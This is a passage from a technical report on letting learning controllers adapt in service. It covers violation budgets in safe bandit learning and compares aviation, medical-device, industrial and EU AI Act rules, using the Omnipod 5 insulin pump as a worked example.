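Some plants can survive a few violations, and allowing them can make learning much faster. Researchers study this trade-off in safe linear bandits. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions whose results are unknown. In the linear version, each action's reward and safety score are weighted sums of its known features, so trying one action also gives information about others.

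A strict learner takes only actions that are safe even in the worst case within its uncertainty range, much as SafeOpt does. A learner with a violation budget may also try actions that are only probably safe. One simple version counts the violations and returns to the strict rule when the budget runs out.

A simpler problem shows how much allowing a few violations can speed up learning. A robot arm has 100 untested speed settings, and above some unknown setting it drops the parcel. It observes only whether the parcel fell. If no drops are allowed, it cannot try any of them. If one drop is allowed, it must go up one setting at a time, which can take 100 trials. With two, it can skip settings until the first drop and then test the skipped ones in order, which takes at most 14 trials. A third drop reduces the maximum to 9, and unlimited drops reduce it to 7, so nearly all the benefit comes from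 the first two.

A violation budget can also remove the information limit on Saligrama's thermal device. Suppose overheating only trips a breaker that resets itself. With one unit of headroom, a worn device would trip the breaker on its second full-power command, so a controller allowed one violation learns in two rounds whether the device is worn. Under the strict probability cap, a healthy device had at most an 18% chance of ever being allowed past the worn device's limits.

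The controller still violates the cap, but it can be the better choice when judged by expected loss. Over 1,000 rounds, a healthy device gains about 968 by running at full power. If one device in ten is worn, the test is worthwhile as long as the loss from a trip is less than about 8,700.

A violation budget greatly reduces wrong refusals by allowing a limited number of wrong permissions. It works only if the system can detect each violation and recover from it fully. Because violations differ in severity, the budget should limit their size as well as their number. For an insulin pump, even one episode of dangerously low blood sugar is too many to allow for the sake of learning.

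## What aviation, medical and industrial rules require

A designer who has decided which changes to gate still has to persuade a regulator. Aviation, medical and industrial regulators differ on what a controller may change in service. Some of their rules are law, some are guidance that an applicant may depart from with good reason, and some are still drafts.

### Why aircraft certification assumes fixed behaviour

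Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* describes how engineers get a conventional flight controller approved. They show that the control algorithm is stable for a model of the aircraft, with enough margin to cover dents, paint and uneven loading. They then show that the software implements that algorithm exactly, behaves deterministically and traces back to written requirements. Finally, they check the result with flight tests.

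A learning controller disrupts this process in two places. First, engineers cannot check stability against a model that the controller will learn only in flight, although Rushby thinks advanced control theory could solve that problem. Second, the software is no longer a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm, and Rushby offers no similar remedy for this.

In the one-gain aircraft, the law k' = γex never changes, and the same flight would always produce the same gain. Some software developers argued on similar grounds that adaptive controllers could satisfy DO-178B, the guidelines that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then endorsed for flight software. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, partly agreed. He sorted the guidelines into 25 topics and judged only six to be harder for adaptive software, including performance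 requirements and test cases but not source code or traceability documents.

Jacklin considers the main difficulty to be specifying what the software should do. Engineers can require a fixed controller to tolerate a stated delay or increase in gain, then measure whether it does. They have no equally accepted measure for a controller whose gains depend on what happened earlier in the flight. DO-178B also had no measure of whether a test plan was good enough. The FAA and its designated engineers had to judge that without precedent, because the FAA had never certified an adaptive flight controller for civil airspace.

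On paper, applicants could propose another way to comply. Nobody had defined one, so engineers generally treated the guidelines as requirements. (DO-178C replaced DO-178B in 2011.)

Certified aircraft change their gains in flight through gain scheduling. Engineers store sets of gains for different speeds, altitudes and configurations, and the computer selects the right set. Rushby says an aircraft often has as many as 30 of these schedules. Engineers can test each set as an ordinary fixed controller in the conditions they chose it for. This is a form of Hauge and Stølen's strategy of constraining the adaptation so that it cannot reach an unsafe configuration. Gain scheduling, like any list of prepared controllers, cannot cover every kind of damage.

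Rushby doubts that certification can usefully cover damage, because an approval would have to specify the damage it assumes, and he considers that almost impossible to do well. For example, a broken surface might come off cleanly or stay attached and flap. He prefers to let an adaptive controller work inside limits enforced by simple certified controllers, as in the Simplex architecture. This arrangement would suit modest tasks such as trimming an aircraft for efficiency.

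After damage, those limits could block the adaptation the aircraft needed, so something would have to remove them. Rushby believes that nobody could certify an automatic switch for this and that pilots would never use a manual one. Supporters of adaptive control often cite the DC-10 that lost its hydraulics near Sioux City, but Rushby responds that a better aircraft is the preferred solution.

The engineering case for adapting by default is strongest right after a fault, which is also when Rushby finds adaptation hardest to certify. A better aircraft would help, but designers cannot add redundancy against every kind of damage.

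### The positions of the FAA and EASA

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The roadmap, first released in August 2024 (FAA briefing, 2024), is a plan for developing methods and has no legal force.

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI. They require an aircraft designer to show that a system performs its intended function and that any failure has acceptably limited effects. Manufacturers may collect flight data, retrain the system and release a new version, but each version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA concedes that its software guidance is insufficient even for learned AI, because nobody can trace the weights of a neural network back to requirements.

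The FAA accepts that nobody can qualify every version of a learning AI system, so the safety case would have to cover the learning process or rely on safeguards in the operating environment. The agency describes such systems as "ongoing research topics" and suggests that they may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or recurrent certification.

The roadmap doesn't ban learning in flight, but the binding regulations require proof of safety, and the FAA has no accepted method of proving that a controller is safe if it keeps changing. The agency wants to gain experience first on small drones and experimental aircraft, where it accepts more risk than on scheduled passenger flights.

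The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a firmer position in NPA 2025-07, its draft of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments". Manufacturers would train their systems offline, introduce updates through controlled, documented changes, and monitor systems in service for deviations in performance. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had still not published its responses in September. A second proposal, with requirements for particular areas of aviation, is due to follow.

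EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* restricts even systems that do not learn in service. Aviation grades software by the worst effect of a failure, with level A for catastrophic failures and level B for hazardous ones. EASA will initially accept no machine-learning component at either level. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it will accept only level D, where failures have minor effects. A learning controller whose failure could destroy an airliner would normally be level A, so it would be outside these limits even if engineers froze it before the first flight.

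EASA (2026) has since released a draft update that covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Comments closed on 12 August 2026. A manufacturer can train a policy by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it, so the draft does not allow learning in flight just by covering reinforcement learning.

EASA can also use a special condition to make its guidance, which is otherwise advisory, binding on an individual applicant. One such condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), followed proposals to put neural networks in aircraft. It requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in the agency's first guidance paper on machine learning.

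### Predetermined change control plans for medical devices

A manufacturer applying to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market a medical device can include a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes to the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, is the legal basis for predetermined change control plans. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives detailed advice. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025) notes that this guidance is not binding.

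A plan has three parts. Suppose a manufacturer wants to retrain the software that predicts glucose in an insulin pump. With invented numbers, the plan might contain the following:

- **Description of modifications.** Engineers will retrain the network up to four times a year. Its inputs, its outputs and the patients it serves will stay the same.
- **Modification protocol.** They will test each new version on patients whose data they did not use in training. The average error must be no larger than before, and the software must miss fewer than 2% of dangerous lows.
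- **Impact assessment.** A worse prediction could cause an overdose, so the pump keeps its independent low-glucose cut-off, which no update can alter.

If an update fails its test, the manufacturer cannot install it under the plan. According to Ballard Spahr, a change that fails its criteria or falls outside the plan needs a new submission.

The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of changes, each specific enough to verify and validate (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). A change described as "improve the algorithm with new data" would be too vague because nobody could say in advance what test it should pass.

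A plan can also cover changes that the software makes by itself, or "continuous learning", as well as those that need human review, according to the National Law Review. Healthcare Dive reports that the manufacturer should state which kind it intends, and whether every device will receive the same update or updates will differ between clinics or patients. A learning controller could therefore qualify in principle if its engineers can describe in advance what it may learn and how the software will test the result.

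The plan works as a gate that the FDA approves and the manufacturer operates, so it has the same statistical weaknesses as any gate. Each retraining creates another chance for a bad version to pass. To show with 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than 2% of dangerous lows, engineers need test data with about 150 lows, and the software must detect every one.

Small losses can also accumulate. If the protocol lets each version be up to one percentage point less accurate than the one before, ten updates could lower accuracy by ten points while passing every test. Comparing each version with the one the FDA originally reviewed would prevent this.

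### An insulin pump that adapts with each change of Pod

The FDA has already authorised a controller that learns in service, Insulet's Omnipod 5, which delivers insulin automatically to people with type 1 diabetes. The FDA cleared it in January 2022, before section 515C existed, so its permission to adapt comes from the clearance of the algorithm, not from a plan under that section.

A sensor under the skin sends a glucose reading every five minutes to the Pod, a small disposable pump worn on the body. The algorithm predicts glucose 60 minutes ahead, then raises, lowers or pauses insulin to bring glucose towards a target, which the patient or clinician sets between 110 and 150 mg/dL. This loop is ordinary feedback and involves no learning.

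Learning happens more slowly, when the patient replaces the Pod at least every three days. At each replacement, the algorithm updates its estimate of daily insulin need from the system's record of recent daily use, including doses the patient requests for meals. It uses that estimate to compute a new baseline rate, around which the five-minute loop makes its adjustments. A first-time user has no history, so the algorithm starts from the basal rates (steady background doses) that the user or clinician has programmed.

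According to Insulet's user guide, the pump always pauses automated delivery when the sensor reads below 60 mg/dL. If the algorithm delivers the maximum allowed, or pauses delivery, for too long, an alarm prompts the patient to check the glucose reading. The patient then has to use manual mode for at least five minutes before automation can resume.

If sensor readings stop arriving for about 20 minutes, the pump stops adjusting the dose and delivers either the learned baseline or the rate programmed for manual mode, whichever is lower. A mistake in learning therefore cannot raise the fallback dose above the programmed one. Using the lower rate risks high glucose but protects against low glucose, which can cause harm much faster.

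Within these limits, the Omnipod 5 adapts by default. The algorithm requires about 48 hours of history before it updates the baseline, which is a small gate on the amount of data. But nothing tests whether the new baseline is better than the old one, and neither a clinician nor the FDA approves it. In this report's terms, the design is permissive, and the FDA gated it once, when it authorized the device.

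The main trial of the Omnipod 5 tested the system while it was adapting. Brown, Forlenza and colleagues (2021) enrolled 112 children and 129 adults and teenagers, who used their usual treatment for two weeks and then the system for three months. The share of time with glucose in the recommended range rose by 15.6 percentage points in the children, or 3.7 hours a day, and by 9.3 points in the older group. Time below 70 mg/dL fell from a median of 2.0% to 1.1% in the older group and hardly changed in the children. Three people had severe low glucose, and one had ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin.

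A Pod change every three days gives about 30 per person in three months, so the trial covered roughly 7,000 updates. This is direct evidence about the learning process, which the FAA says it has no method to assess. The trial had no control group and did not test the pump with learning switched off, so it supports the safety and benefit of the whole system but cannot separate the effect of learning from that of the five-minute feedback. Three severe events in about 60 person-years are also too few to estimate the rate precisely.

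### Industrial functional safety

In factories and process plants, engineers usually separate the system that runs the process from the system that prevents accidents. IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, is voluntary unless a law, contract or sector standard requires it. It ranks safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function that operates continuously, SIL 2 means less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

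The 2010 edition rates how suitable various software design techniques are at each level. Two of them resemble online learning: the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults, and dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself while running. The standard makes no recommendation for or against either at SIL 1, and rates both "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. Engineers can still use them, but must justify the choice in the safety plan and get the assessor's agreement.

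The rules on modification are a bigger obstacle. Before changing safety software, engineers must analyse how the change could affect safety. If it could, they must return to the appropriate stage of development and repeat the work from there. Developers could not do this for every change if a controller adjusts its own parameters every second, so they would have to argue that the adaptation was part of the original design.

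Operating data could not replace this process. To show with 95% confidence that a function has less than one dangerous failure per million hours, engineers would need about 3 million hours without such a failure, or 342 years on one machine. Running 342 machines for a year would supply those hours, but the evidence would apply to a single controller only if all the machines kept the same parameters.

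A learning controller has much more freedom outside the safety function. Suppose it runs a water heater, and a separate, fixed device cuts the power if the water gets too hot. IEC 61508 doesn't require the learning controller to meet a SIL, provided the safety argument relies on it very little. The designer may not claim that it causes dangerous failures less often than once per 100,000 hours (about 11 years). If the target is no more than one scalding accident in 10,000 years, the cut-off may fail at most about once in every 900 times it is needed.

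This arrangement, which Diemert and Weber also favour, is permissive for the learner and strict for the device that protects people from it. Its safety still depends on how often learning causes a dangerous overshoot. If that happened every month instead of every 11 years, the same cut-off would let through an accident about every 75 years.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, offers information but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether existing safety standards are enough, other methods can fill the gaps, or no adequate methods are known. It also grades how the AI is used, from making decisions inside a safety function to having no effect on safety because other measures isolate it. The learning heater with a separate cut-off would be near the no-effect end of that scale. A learner that controlled the cut-off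 would be at the other end, and existing methods would be harder to apply because it keeps learning. The same committee has been working on a follow-up specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, intended to set requirements.

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from January 2027, sets binding requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and this explicitly applies during the machine's learning phase too. An outside body must assess any machine-learning component with self-evolving behaviour that performs a safety function.

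Under this rule, a robot arm could learn a faster route between two points, but it could not learn to reduce the protective distance around a worker in a way that might be dangerous. The rule does not include a method for proving that a learned change is harmless.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding and explicitly mentions continued learning. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including AI safety components of products that already need outside assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. Safety components used to run critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supplies, are also high-risk.

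Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before sale and another after any "substantial modification". The Act defines this as an unplanned change that affects compliance with its requirements, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change is not substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The provider must also describe the technical measures that will keep the system compliant as it changes.

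This resembles the FDA's approach, but the Act gives much less detail about how to test each change. A provider might write that an insulin pump can learn any baseline rate up to a stated maximum, and explain how the pump enforces that maximum. The assessment would determine whether this is specific enough. The description also has to match what the learner can do. If the learner could change its predictions for children in a way the provider never described, the exception would not cover that change.

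Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and deal with any loops that remain. For example, an insulin pump might give slightly too much insulin, and the patient might eat extra snacks to avoid low glucose. The snacks keep the glucose record normal despite the high insulin total, so the learner's estimate of the patient's insulin needs is too high.

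This is a version of the water heater problem, where steady operation had more than one possible explanation. Checking glucose alone would not reveal the error, but recording the snacks or cautiously trying a lower dose might.

Most of these duties do not yet apply. The original dates for high-risk systems were August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment in force since 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The December 2027 date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, including critical infrastructure. The August 2028 date applies to AI in products regulated under other EU laws.

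The EU AI Act applies to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes aviation rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* gives this as the reason for its current rulemaking. The aviation rules could be stricter than the Act, because EASA's draft does not allow certified aviation systems to continue learning, while the Act makes provision for systems that do.

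### Evidence, judges and the scope of permission

The regimes differ most in who examines each change after the first approval.

| Regime | Legal status | Main evidence | Who judges it | What one permission covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, AI trained beforehand | Binding regulations; methods for AI still in development | Design records, analysis and tests | FAA | One version |
| EASA's proposal | Draft | Training data, tests and monitoring in service | Aviation authority | One version, with no learning in operation |
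| FDA change plan | Law, with non-binding guidance | Test methods and pass marks set in advance | FDA judges the plan; the manufacturer judges each update | A listed set of changes |
| Omnipod 5 | FDA clearance | Clinical trial of the adapting system | FDA judges the algorithm; nobody judges each update | Every baseline the algorithm can learn |
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary standard | Development process, analysis and tests | Independent assessor | One version, with a new analysis for each change |
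| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, applying from January 2027 | Manufacturer's risk assessment | Outside body, if a learning component performs a safety function | Changes that cannot create a hazard |
| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Technical documentation and conformity assessment | Outside body for many products; usually the provider for infrastructure | Changes determined in advance |

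Permission that covers a range saves time but requires broader evidence. To get one set of gains approved, engineers have to show that those gains are safe. To get every gain between 0 and 6 approved, they have to show that each is safe in every condition where the learner might choose it, and that moving between them is safe too. Ng and Kim's two matrices would each pass as a single version, but a range containing both would fail.

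The Omnipod 5 can meet this standard more easily than most controllers. It learns a single quantity, changes it at most every few days, and falls back to a dose that a clinician or patient chose beforehand. Hundreds of people could try it under medical supervision before the FDA decided whether to clear it. An adaptive controller for a damaged aircraft has to find several gains within seconds and may have no safe settings to fall back on. Engineers can simulate thousands of such failures, but they cannot run a comparable trial with damaged airliners.
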